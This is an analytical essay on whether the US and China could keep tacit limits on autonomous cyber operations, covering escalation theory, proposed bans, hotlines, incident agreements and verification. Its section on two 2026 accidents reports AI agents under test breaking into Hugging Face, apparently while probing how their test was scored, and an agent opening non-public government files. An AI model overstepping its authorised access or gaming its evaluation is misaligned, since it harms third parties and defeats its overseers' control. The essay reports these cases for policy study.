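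Fischerkeller (2018), in a longer paper also called *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, qualifies the theory by warning that a state that keeps losing the competition may see no way to recover except by escalating beyond it. The side that is ahead therefore has a reason to hold back. Fischerkeller and Harknett also concede that some states may try to make very disruptive operations seem normal, and that uncertainty about what is acceptable could cause unintended escalation.

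The record fits the theory fairly well. Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* reports that Fischerkeller and Harknett count only two observable escalatory operations: Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and a 2014 attack on a German steel mill. The article argues that even Stuxnet reduced tension between the rivals, since Israel was then demanding an air strike on the plant that housed the centrifuges. But there are other possible explanations for this restraint. Healey and Singh point out that the major cyber powers have seldom settled their differences by war since the Cold War, so their cyber operations had few opportunities to start one. They also find that conflict within cyberspace has steadily intensified, even though it has not spread beyond cyberspace.

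Autonomous operations pose two problems for the theory. The upper bound limits only effects, so A may use any software as long as the damage stays below that of an armed attack. The fifth step also assumes that a state's actions reflect its decisions. If A's software enters a network that no one in A chose, B may infer a rule that A did not intend.

### Whether secret acts can teach a rule

An obvious objection to the whole theory is that states can learn a rule from another state's conduct only if they see it and know who is responsible, and many cyber operations are designed so that the victim sees nothing or can prove nothing. Healey and Singh add that because most states classify their operations, a proportionate reply can look like an unprovoked shock to anyone who doesn't know what prompted it. The reply may also come months later. An attack in March may be a response to something the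 defender's own agencies did the previous summer and never thought of as escalation.

Fischerkeller and Harknett offer a partial reply. Drawing on Schelling, they argue that tacit bargaining works through recognisable patterns and public statements and does not depend on trust. Because rivals are in constant contact, each sees many of the other's operations and can learn from the pattern even if it misreads some. They accept that success depends partly on how well states communicate their interests.

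An act can also be secret from the public without being secret from the enemy. Soviet pilots flew against American aircraft in the Korean War, and American officials knew it. Neither government disclosed this, because publicity could have created pressure for a wider war, and their secrecy helped keep the war limited.

This reply is reasonable for thefts and disruptions that the victim eventually discovers, but it works less well for restraint, because B cannot see the operations that A decided against. Rivals may not learn much even from visible acts. *The cyber spiral?* (Sinnott, 2024) analysed historical wargames from the Cold War and found little evidence that major moves, of the sort people describe as signals, changed what players already believed. Autonomy makes learning harder still, because B may work out that A was in its network, and even what A did there, without finding out whether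 a person approved it. From experience alone, states are therefore more likely to learn a rule about damage than one about human approval.

### Cyberattacks as the milder option

A rule based on how an attack is carried out depends on people caring about the method as well as the damage, and a survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans do. Respondents read about attacks that caused the same casualties or financial losses but came through computers, from the air or with nuclear weapons. Good Authority reports that they were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack, even one that killed thousands.

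Kreps and Schneider treat this as a firebreak between cyber operations and physical force. The practitioners Sinnott surveyed saw cyber activity as decidedly less escalatory than physical attack, which suggests that professionals recognise the firebreak too. But it has limits. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans support answering a cyberattack in kind, and favour harsher responses as deaths and damage mount.

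Benjamin Jensen and David Banks studied whether more than 100 military officers and students would choose cyberattacks themselves (The Monkey Cage, 2018). In one set of games, players took the Chinese or American side in a worsening dispute in the South China Sea. They often tried to calm the crisis and rarely used offensive cyber operations. Players on the Chinese side tended to wait and gather intelligence, through hacking and other means.

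Jensen and Banks then put the crisis to 800 people recruited online:

| Preferred response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| De-escalate | about 52 per cent |
| Escalate slightly by diplomatic or economic means | 30 per cent |
| Escalate with offensive cyber operations | 18 per cent |

Respondents' restraint does not show that they regarded cyberattacks as mild. If they had thought a cyberattack was a harmless way to show resolve, more of them might have chosen it. Jensen and Banks offer two other explanations: people feel uncomfortable with cyber operations, and an attack reveals the weakness it exploits, so the attacker may not be able to use it again. Respondents might have shown similar restraint if the options had included air strikes instead of cyberattacks.

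In a later paper, *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019), Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations give leaders an "offramp" from a crisis. Their view fits an episode from June 2019, when President Trump called off an air strike after Iran shot down an American drone, and American forces reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead. But *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), which looks at a possible Chinese-American crisis, argues that cyber capabilities differ enough from other weapons to open new routes to a conventional war.

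None of these experiments tested autonomy. They compared cyberattacks with bombings or sanctions and did not specify whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

### Moving part of cyberspace to the grave side

People see nuclear weapons as worse than other weapons that do the same damage, and cyberattacks as less bad. Supporters of a limit on autonomous cyber operations would therefore have to persuade people that these operations are grave and distinct from other cyberattacks, which people regard as mild.

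An autonomous cyber operation could look more forgivable because it takes place on computers and because no person carries it out. In 2019, Trump stressed that the drone Iran shot down had no pilot, and said it would have made a big difference if it had. In that case, the absence of a person made the incident less serious. A government whose software has damaged a rival's network could similarly plead that nobody ordered it.

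Schneider (2020), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, describes a related problem in American strategy. The United States wants other states to regard its routine operations in their networks as too minor to answer with violence, but to regard a serious cyberattack on the United States as grave enough to risk war. Schneider asks how the two thresholds can coexist and writes that the United States has to solve a "hypocrisy problem". Any state that asked its rivals to treat autonomous operations as grave would face the same charge if it used them itself.

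Schneider lists features that raise a threshold, including violent or measurable physical effects, harm to civilians and a means that stands out. Autonomous software doesn't stand out, at least not yet, so the seriousness of crossing a limit would probably have to depend on the target.

Establishing autonomous cyber operations as a separate category could also raise the risk of escalation. The existing firebreak helps stop hacking from leading to armed force. If A and B came to see autonomous operations as grave, B's public might demand force after a breach that it would now dismiss as more hacking.

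### Three possible limits

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The Straits Times describes them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly endorsed them by then.

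Sisson would allow only a human to initiate an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously and from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. He would also protect critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare.

The proposals overlap but differ in some cases. Under Sisson's rule, as reported, an officer could start an operation and let the software choose its path from there. Jiang's ban on attacking "autonomously" could cover those later choices. Sisson's "strategically important" infrastructure might include B's military fuel network, while Jiang's examples are services that civilians depend on. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because without one, both states could use the phrase while allowing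 very different amounts of autonomy. Neither proposal would ban every autonomous operation.

The narrowest limit would rule out autonomous attacks on nuclear command and control. It is probably also the easiest to make people care about, because they already take nuclear weapons especially seriously.

Its weak point is the word "attack". Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that rivals have reasons to break into nuclear command systems, to gather intelligence in peacetime and to attack the other side's nuclear forces in wartime. A program that is only reading data may look like one preparing to disable something. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* includes this confusion among the ways a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack. A ban on all autonomous entry would be clearer, but intelligence agencies might refuse to give up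 that access. B also can't mark the edges of its nuclear networks for A's software to avoid without showing A where those networks are.

Now suppose B guards its warning network with software that automatically disables the source of any intrusion. This defensive counterstrike stays within the limit if A's spies are working from an ordinary server, but crosses it within seconds if their machine also serves A's nuclear command. B could program the software to leave nuclear systems alone, but the software would have to recognise them.

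**No autonomous attack on critical civilian infrastructure.** In a 2015 report, a United Nations expert group suggested a similar norm, that states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure. It also suggested that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The process deadlocked in 2017, but UN groups reaffirmed these voluntary norms in 2021.

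The words "knowingly" and "intentionally" leave a gap for autonomous software. If a state's program enters a power grid that nobody told it to attack, the state can truthfully say that it neither knew about this nor intended it. To close the gap, states would have to accept responsibility for what their software does, even when nobody intended it.

This limit has a poor record even without autonomy. In December 2015, a few months after the UN report, hackers whom Western governments link to Russia cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. "Critical" can also be defined broadly. A 2013 American directive listed 16 critical sectors, including one that covers shopping centres and stadiums. Many networks serve both soldiers and civilians, so A could call a fuel system a military target while B calls it civilian.

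Among autonomous cyber operations, automated counterstrikes cause the most trouble. Intruders often work through hijacked machines, and one of these could be in a hospital. Software that disabled the apparent source of an attack could then shut down part of the hospital, possibly in a country uninvolved in the conflict.

One possible rule would ban all autonomous cyber operations without human approval. Like "no gas", it is simple and has no exceptions for particular targets, as Schelling's argument recommends. But states have already crossed this line. The Iranian plant that Stuxnet damaged was not connected to the internet, so the program had to find its target and act without step-by-step instructions. That made Stuxnet an autonomous cyber operation as defined here, well before modern AI. Supporters of a new limit would have to ban such programs too, or explain why modern AI is different.

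B would also struggle to check that A was keeping the rule. A very fast operation in hundreds of places at once would suggest that nobody was approving each step, but a slower one could be run with or without that approval. Even if someone did approve each step, the approval could be as empty as that of the officer with a hundred targets an hour to approve.

One advantage of the rule is that it could draw a fairly clear line for automated defence. B's software could automatically block an intruder inside B's own network, but it would need human approval to disable a foreign machine. The edge of a state's own networks could therefore serve as the boundary, like the river in Schelling's map puzzle.

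B would lose some speed, though it could still shut intruders out automatically. Current strategy is the bigger obstacle. Schneider quotes an American defence strategy that aims to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", which usually means in somebody else's network. A government that calls this defence will not easily accept limiting its defence to its own networks, though it could still have a person approve each operation abroad.

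The table applies the three limits to particular cases.

| Conduct | No autonomous attack on nuclear command | No autonomous attack on critical civilian infrastructure | No autonomous operation without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hackers black out a city on a general's order | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Software explores a nuclear command network but only reads | Allowed, unless entry counts as attack | Allowed | Crosses |
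| Software shuts down a fuel network that soldiers and civilians share | Allowed | Disputed | Crosses |
| Defensive software ejects an intruder from its own network | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Defensive software disables a hijacked hospital server abroad | Allowed | Crosses | Crosses |

In the first row, all three rules permit a blackout that a person ordered, which may look perverse. Other rules, including the laws of war, may forbid it. A limit on autonomy can only ensure that a person made the decision to cause the blackout.

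### Cheap code and the limits of a ban

Dubber and Lazar doubt that prohibition can work. Offensive software is fairly cheap, easy to deny and especially useful to small powers. States can't readily verify a ban, because showing an inspector how an attack works lets the other side repair the weakness. Code also leaks, as it did in 2016 and 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools belonging to the American National Security Agency and other attackers soon used them. Dubber and Lazar expect that criminals or other non-state groups could eventually build autonomous agents. A ban would then restrain cautious actors but not those most willing to take risks, and it might lull defenders into spending less on protection.

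They expect states to be tempted by autonomous cyber agents as well. A government that feared losing its leaders or its communication links could set up a "cyber dead hand", a counterpart to the Soviet Perimeter system. This would appeal most to countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. They recommend stopping the spread of these agents, researching ways to disable them, and building infrastructure that people can run by hand.

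Much of this is persuasive against a universal ban, but less so against a norm among a few major powers, which can be useful without binding everyone. The limit on gas lasted between the main European powers while Italy was breaking it in Ethiopia. A criminal gang with an autonomous agent could do great harm, but it could not follow up with missiles. If the United States and China kept such software out of each other's nuclear command systems, they would remove one route to a nuclear crisis even if no other country joined them. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that informal efforts at stability in cyberspace have had modest success.

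Outsiders still matter because B may blame A for their attacks. Under the repeated-game model's illustrative payoffs, if B detects one crossing in four, restraint can last in calm times only if B wrongly blames A in fewer than one period in eight. In a lasting crisis, the limit is one in sixteen. Major powers can therefore probably tolerate a few outsiders but not many, unless they get better at identifying attackers.

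### Two accidents in 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's software show how hard it can be to trace a cyberattack to its source. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

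Suppose the victim had been a Chinese ministry, and Beijing had called Washington on 14 July to ask who was responsible. American officials could have asked OpenAI and passed on an honest denial. A week later they would have had to retract it, and to Beijing they would have looked like a government caught lying.

The motive would have been no easier to identify. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. An intelligence analyst who saw hundreds of coordinated intruders would probably suspect a well-funded state long before considering that the intrusion came from a test.

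The other incident did less damage but raises a harder question about intent. In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. Australia, a close American ally, had little reason to suspect an American plot, but a rival would probably have been more suspicious. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), an experiment with 2,025 Americans, found that people support retaliation less when they are less sure who is responsible, but that this depends on who the suspect is.

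If the portal had belonged to China, its investigators would have found that someone had read government files, and they would have traced the access to OpenAI, an American company that had won a Pentagon contract the year before. They would naturally have concluded that this was espionage, either by the company for the American government or by an agency using the company's systems as cover. An assurance that the software had acted by itself would have done little to convince them, since a guilty government would have said the same.

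In calm times, even this reading might have done little harm. States spy on each other constantly, and the act falls well within what Fischerkeller and Harknett call agreed competition. China might have protested, repaired the portal and perhaps responded in kind. But China could have seen the same act as preparation for an attack when there was a standoff in the strait and the files concerned troop movements.

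It is also unclear whether the agent would have crossed any of the three limits. Reading files is not an attack, so the limits on nuclear command and infrastructure would not apply. The rule requiring human approval for every operation would apply only if it covered companies as well as armed forces. A government could avoid a rule that covered only armed forces by leaving the work to a contractor, but under a broader rule the United States would have to answer for software that its officials neither ordered nor knew about.

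## Measures that could strengthen a limit

A measure strengthens a limit only if it changes something A and B weigh when deciding whether to keep it. In the repeated-game model, four things matter: how likely B is to detect a crossing, how often B raises a false alarm, what A gains by crossing, and what A loses when restraint collapses. The table shows the effect of changing each in turn, starting from the model's hardest case, a lasting crisis with poor detection and some false alarms. The second column gives the lowest δ at which a state does better by keeping the limit than by crossing it, where δ is the weight the state puts on the next period compared with this one.

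| Change to the hardest case | Lowest δ at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| None | 1.05 |
| Halve the false alarms | 0.98 |
| Double the chance of detection | 0.97 |
| Halve the gain from crossing | 1.00 |
| Double the loss when restraint collapses | 1.00 |
| All four together | 0.65 |

With these invented numbers, no single change helps much, because the limit would still be worth keeping only for a government that values next month almost exactly as much as this one, and few do. All four changes together would make it worth keeping for a state that values next month only two-thirds as much.

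### Talking during an incident

An incident channel mainly reduces false alarms. If state A's software gets into state B's fuel network by mistake, A can say so before B concludes that the intrusion was deliberate.

American officials proposed such an arrangement to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the resulting channel and dialogue have no means of enforcement or verification. They don't restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of power between the two, so she classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other, rather than arms control. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations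 allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

He and Bessent chaired a first round of talks in September, and the two governments set the next for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, goes further and calls for agreed grades of risk, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and consequences for a state that fails to report. Such rules would take the channel some way towards arms control.

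The channel also needs people and procedures. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until 20 July, so no hotline could have carried that information sooner. Melanie Sisson proposes that incidents involving nuclear command reach both leaders quickly. But the two countries prepared for the November round through their trade talks, so finance officials might have to pass news of a military incident to generals, and a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the contact.

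The main precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and American carriers launched aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier where the aircraft were going and why, and Soviet forces in the area could compare the flights with the message. A message about stray software would also need to include something B could check. A could list the machines the program had reached and say when the program would shut down, and B could watch whether it did.

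China has often not answered American attempts to make contact during a crisis. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, when the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023 it refused a call from the American defence secretary just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts that November.

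The refusals of 2022 and 2023, at least, were political choices that better equipment would not have prevented. Some Chinese officials have argued that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, which gives China a reason to leave the risk in place. Schelling suspected the Soviet Union of similar reasoning about limited war. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, favour building a habit of talking before a crisis. If the two sides used the channel every month for minor faults, answering it would be routine and would look less like a concession.

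### Rules for machines that meet

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft harassed each other at sea and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with this through rules of conduct and did not limit the size of either fleet. It works roughly as follows:

1. Ships follow the international rules for preventing collisions and keep clear of each other's formations.
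2. A ship that is shadowing another stays far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. The agreement sets no fixed distance.
3. Crews do not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, and pilots do not make mock attacks on ships or drop objects near them.
4. Ships use recognised signals to show what they are doing, for example when they are about to launch aircraft or when submarines are exercising nearby.
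5. Each side gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
6. After an incident, the two sides exchange information through their naval attachés, and the navies meet every year to review what happened.

These rules make breaches easier to detect, because the other crew can see most of them. They also reduce false alarms, since a captain no longer has to guess whether a gun pointing at the bridge is routine. Captains had their own reasons to comply, because neither navy wanted to lose ships in a collision.

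Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near foreign forces, and provide for the two militaries to share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult each other, possibly over a hotline. They mainly argue that outsiders can see what a drone does but not how it is programmed. A rule that a drone must turn away at a certain line is therefore easier to check than a rule about who controls it.

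A limit could be stronger if it enforced itself, so that breaking it harmed the state that broke it. If every state announced that its autonomous ships would fire only if fired upon, no state would gain by shooting at one unless it wanted a fight, and two such ships could meet safely. One state could start this alone by declaring its own rule, much as a driver might announce that he will keep to the right.

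Horowitz and Scharre also consider marking systems with lights, paint or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, and keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas. But a state can mark its systems falsely, and observers may misunderstand even honest markings. Incidents are also most likely in disputed territory, where a state might fear that keeping its drones away would weaken its claim.

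The evidence for such agreements is mixed. Horowitz and Scharre note that the 1972 Soviet-American agreement is seen as a success, but that American and Chinese ships and aircraft have continued to have dangerous encounters despite comparable agreements signed in 1998 and 2014. The 1972 agreement came during a period of better relations, which may explain part of its success, though it survived the return of hostility in the 1980s. It applied only on the high seas, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

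An agreement of this kind would be harder to apply to autonomous cyber operations, because a program inside B's network is designed to stay hidden. Marking the systems that are off limits may be more practical than marking the attacking software. The Red Cross has been developing a digital emblem that would identify the computer systems of hospitals and relief organisations, as a red cross does on an ambulance. The emblem could help an automated counterstrike avoid a hospital server. It would not suit nuclear command networks, since it would show an attacker where they are.

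### Declarations and summits

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train operators, test systems thoroughly, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, but not China, Russia or India.

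A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in the same month. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed the first summit's call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, a similar number backed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

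These texts could make crossing a limit more damaging for a state, since breaking a public promise harms its reputation. They do little to improve detection. Horowitz and Scharre add that officials who want more testing can cite the texts in arguments within their own ministries. They also warn that a statement that plainly contradicts a state's conduct can damage both the state's credibility and the norm. The most telling fact for a tacit limit between the United States and China is that both were willing to support a vague text in 2023, but by 2026 neither would sign one.

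### Restraint that a rival can believe

B may doubt A's promise even if A means it. Patell and Guest (2026) study an extreme case in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They suppose that the United States might obtain AI powerful enough to threaten rival states' survival, and ask how it could convince those states in advance that it would not do so. If it failed, they might attack first.

The answer depends on how the promise affects A's later choice. G is what A would gain by breaking the promise. In the table, s is a loss that A bears whatever it does, c is a penalty that A incurs only if it breaks the promise, and r is a deposit that A gets back only if it keeps the promise. The examples are illustrative.

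| Method | Example | A's result if it breaks the promise | A's result if it keeps the promise | When keeping it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | A pays for a joint safety laboratory | G − s | −s | Never, if G is above zero |
| Instalment cost | A has to fund the laboratory every year | G − s | −s | Never, if G is above zero |
| Tied hands | A's president makes a public promise | G − c | 0 | When c exceeds G |
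| Reducible cost | A places assets in escrow | G − s | r − s | When r exceeds G |
| Foreclosure | A makes the act impossible | No such option | 0 | Always, if B can check |

Sunk and instalment costs cancel out because A bears them whether or not it crosses the limit. They could still reveal A's intentions if only a peaceful state would bear them, but Patell and Guest argue that here an aggressive state would too, since it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is ready. Tied hands and escrow work better because they reduce the net gain from crossing. Public promises are probably too weak alone, since voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a dominant state may not care what others think.

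A promise can also weaken between the time a state makes it and the time the state is tempted to break it. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made much richer and stronger. The state's intentions can also change if a new government takes over or the old one finds that it likes having the power.

Foreclosure avoids these problems, but it is hardest to achieve with software. A could write respect for other states' sovereignty into its model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. Patell and Guest think this would have some value as a signal even if people could get around it. As a guarantee it fails at several points:

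- Developers can't yet make AI systems reliably refuse a request, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo its training.
- B would have to be sure that A had no other advanced system hidden in a secret data centre.
- A system that refused to design weapons could still contribute to research that others turned into weapons.
- It could also help to build a successor without the same restriction.

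Patell and Guest concede that complete reassurance is probably impossible in the extreme case, where AI might give the United States world dominance. But real rivals would be unsure whether such dominance is possible and whether the United States would achieve it or abuse it, so several partial measures together might be enough to keep them from attacking. Reassurance should also be easier for the narrower limits on military AI, because keeping autonomous software out of nuclear command networks means giving up much less than world dominance. However, Frudd reports that Bessent said of AI in November that "we must stay ahead", a public position that works against this strategy.

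### What an inspector can see

An inspector can count missiles or measure a bomber, but the difference between a drone that needs a person's approval and one that does not may be a single software setting. Reading the code would reveal the weapon's weaknesses, and the owner could load a different version after the inspector left. Even an honest demonstration would show only that the drone can wait for approval, not that it always will.

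Inspectors could instead check records of past attacks. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who study arms control, proposed a method that would work roughly like this:

1. Each time a weapon fires, it stores what the operator saw and did.
2. A computer turns the record into a short code, called a hash. Any change to the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the record.
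3. The state gives the hash to an outside body and keeps the record secret.
4. If someone later questions an attack, the state shows inspectors that one record, and they check that it matches the hash.

This could raise the chance of detection without exposing every operation. It could also reduce false alarms, because an innocent state could clear itself. But someone could still press "approve" without looking, and a state could run some weapons outside the system. A state might also refuse to open a record because doing so would show how well its sensors worked. For cyber operations, the record would probably reveal the weakness the software had exploited, so intelligence agencies would be even less willing to share it.

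Some limits need less verification than others. Horowitz and Scharre argue that a state that wants human control over nuclear launch for its own reasons loses little if a rival cheats, so it can adopt the rule without first confirming that the rival complies. The main exception is a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, because giving up an automatic response could make it quicker to fire on a false alarm.

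### Shared definitions

Better sensors and records help only if A and B agree on what they are looking for. Jiang warns that both states could use the term "meaningful human control" but mean different amounts of autonomy, and their official documents give some support to this warning.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. China's working papers in Geneva describe a much narrower category of unacceptable autonomous weapons. A weapon falls into it only if it is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that finds and attacks radars by itself but can be recalled is therefore autonomous by the American definition but not unacceptable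 by the Chinese one. China could support a ban on unacceptable weapons and still field this drone, and American observers might accuse it of cheating.

The November understanding also leaves open whether a commander must confirm every strike, a question that Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises. Agreeing on an answer would reduce false alarms with less effort than any inspection could.

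Comparing judgments on specific cases may clarify a limit better than a formal definition would. Officials from both sides could take a few dozen invented cases, such as a drone that loses its link or an officer with 36 seconds per target, and separately mark each one as acceptable or not. They would then know where they disagreed, even if they never settled on general wording. The risk is that the exercise would show a rival what a state plans to do and how far the rival could go without provoking a response. Unofficial talks carry less of this risk because the participants don't commit their governments, but for the same reason their answers are weaker evidence of what those governments would do.

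### Doctrine, procurement and law

A state can also build a limit into its forces' equipment and training. This reduces the gain from crossing the limit, because a force that has never bought or practised with a fully autonomous weapon can't use one well at short notice. Technical controls can also make unauthorised crossings less likely. In the 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons in Europe, so that neither a rogue officer nor an ally could use them without authority from Washington. A similar lock could prevent software from leaving its assigned network until a second person entered a code.

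The American directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

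The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, since the "appropriate" level of judgment can be very low in some settings. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would not have slowed A's operation against B's fuel network. Because an administration can rewrite a directive without Congress, Senator Kelly's Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act would, if passed, give human accountability a firmer basis in law.

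China has published mainly diplomatic papers on military AI. In a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, it recognised that the technology could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. It has published no counterpart to the American directive, so outsiders can't tell which officers must approve an autonomous weapon or whether anyone can waive the requirement. Lonergan notes that China also sees AI as a risk to the security of the Communist Party. The Party insists on controlling the army, so it has its own reasons to distrust weapons that act without orders. This distrust may restrain China more than its diplomatic statements do.

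For a tacit limit, the difference in openness between the two countries matters as much as their rules. A private Chinese rule could prevent accidents, but it would not help American officers predict what China would do. American rules are more public, so they are better evidence of how the United States would act, though a rival will also notice the waiver. Horowitz and Scharre add that democracies are more likely to comply with agreements they sign, partly because their bureaucracies enforce them, so democracies may lose more if the other side cheats.

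### Whether to write the limit down

Writing a limit down can create common knowledge, since each side knows the other has read the same words. Horowitz and Scharre think rules for autonomous systems would probably have to be in writing, though not legally binding, to make expectations clear. Captains could hardly have worked out the signals in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement by watching each other.

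The argument against drafting is that it exposes disagreements that states would otherwise have left alone. The first version of the American Political Declaration included a commitment to human control over nuclear use, but the United States dropped it from the version that other states endorsed later in 2023. A year later, Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in a single sentence. Horowitz and Scharre also warn that disputes over details can derail negotiations or lead states to set up rival forums, as they think has happened with cyber rules.

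Precise wording can also invite conduct just short of the limit. The 1899 declaration banned projectiles that spread gas, and Germany released gas from cylinders instead. If a rule prohibited programs from altering data in a nuclear command network, an intelligence agency would conclude that reading the data was acceptable. In the negotiations of the early 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans resisted. A fixed distance would have been easier to cite in a complaint, but it might have encouraged captains to sail right up to it.

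The argument against putting a limit in writing is strongest where two states already share an expectation and drafting would only expose where they disagree about its scope. That may be true of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is not true of autonomous cyber operations, where nobody has shown that a shared expectation exists. Leaving a limit on those operations unwritten protects very little, and an open disagreement would at least warn each side not to count on the other's restraint. The two governments could write detailed procedures, including what to report, to whom and how fast, and state the prohibition in one plain sentence without a list of exceptions. They would still disagree about some cases, but they would have a channel for discussing them.

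## How a crisis could break a limit

Procedures for a crisis help only if leaders still follow them when they are losing or have only minutes to decide. In the repeated-game model, a leader who understands the situation crosses a limit because crossing has become worth more. In practice, a limit can also break because an outdated order is still in force, because someone misreads a fault, or because each step towards the breach looked too small to matter.

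### Six pressures

Suppose A and B both require an officer to approve each action their software takes in the other's networks. B drops the requirement, so its software acts in seconds while A's waits minutes for a signature. A's commanders start to think they are losing because of their own rule. They let officers approve actions in batches, and then let the software proceed unless someone objects. B now has no reason to bring its rule back. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the common fear that such speed could produce "flash wars". The pressure to loosen the rule is weaker where a few minutes make no difference, as in an operation that took months to prepare.

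Under pre-delegation, leaders who fear losing contact with their forces give permission before a crisis, and each headquarters below them turns it into standing orders and software settings. If the leaders want to recall the permission once the crisis comes, the enemy may already be jamming the links they need, and units may doubt that the recall is genuine. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that an officer with authority to use nuclear weapons might also mistake a local communications failure for an attack.

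Some capabilities can be lost before they are used. A way into an enemy's network, for example, usually depends on a flaw that the enemy can repair. Once B starts searching its systems, A's specialists warn that they could lose years of work by evening. A's leaders then have to choose between using the access now and losing it. B may reason the same way about its missiles if it thinks A could soon stop it from launching them.

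A limit can also wear away slowly. A's software reads files in a network at the edge of B's nuclear command, and B decides that this is not worth a confrontation. Next A alters a maintenance log, and then it delays a test message. Each step is only slightly worse than the one B let pass, so B has no obvious point at which to object. A concludes that B doesn't mind, and may be surprised when B finally objects.

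Accidents cause trouble because the victim often sees the effect before the software's owner knows about it. The victim has to explain the event using what it already believes about the owner, which in a standoff is the worst. The owner then denies responsibility, perhaps sincerely but wrongly, as American officials could have done after the Hugging Face attack.

Sometimes A has done nothing. A third party breaks into B's network through machines in A, B retaliates before its investigators have finished, and A sees an unprovoked attack. Acton gives a real example of the first part. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, American officials discovered that someone had broken into military networks. They assumed it was Iraq, but the intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

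Most of these pressures are older than AI.

| Pressure | An older form | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Railway timetables for mobilising armies in 1914 | A person's approval becomes the slowest part of the operation |
| Pre-delegation | Eisenhower's advance permission for some commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency | The permission can go to software, which won't hesitate because something feels wrong |
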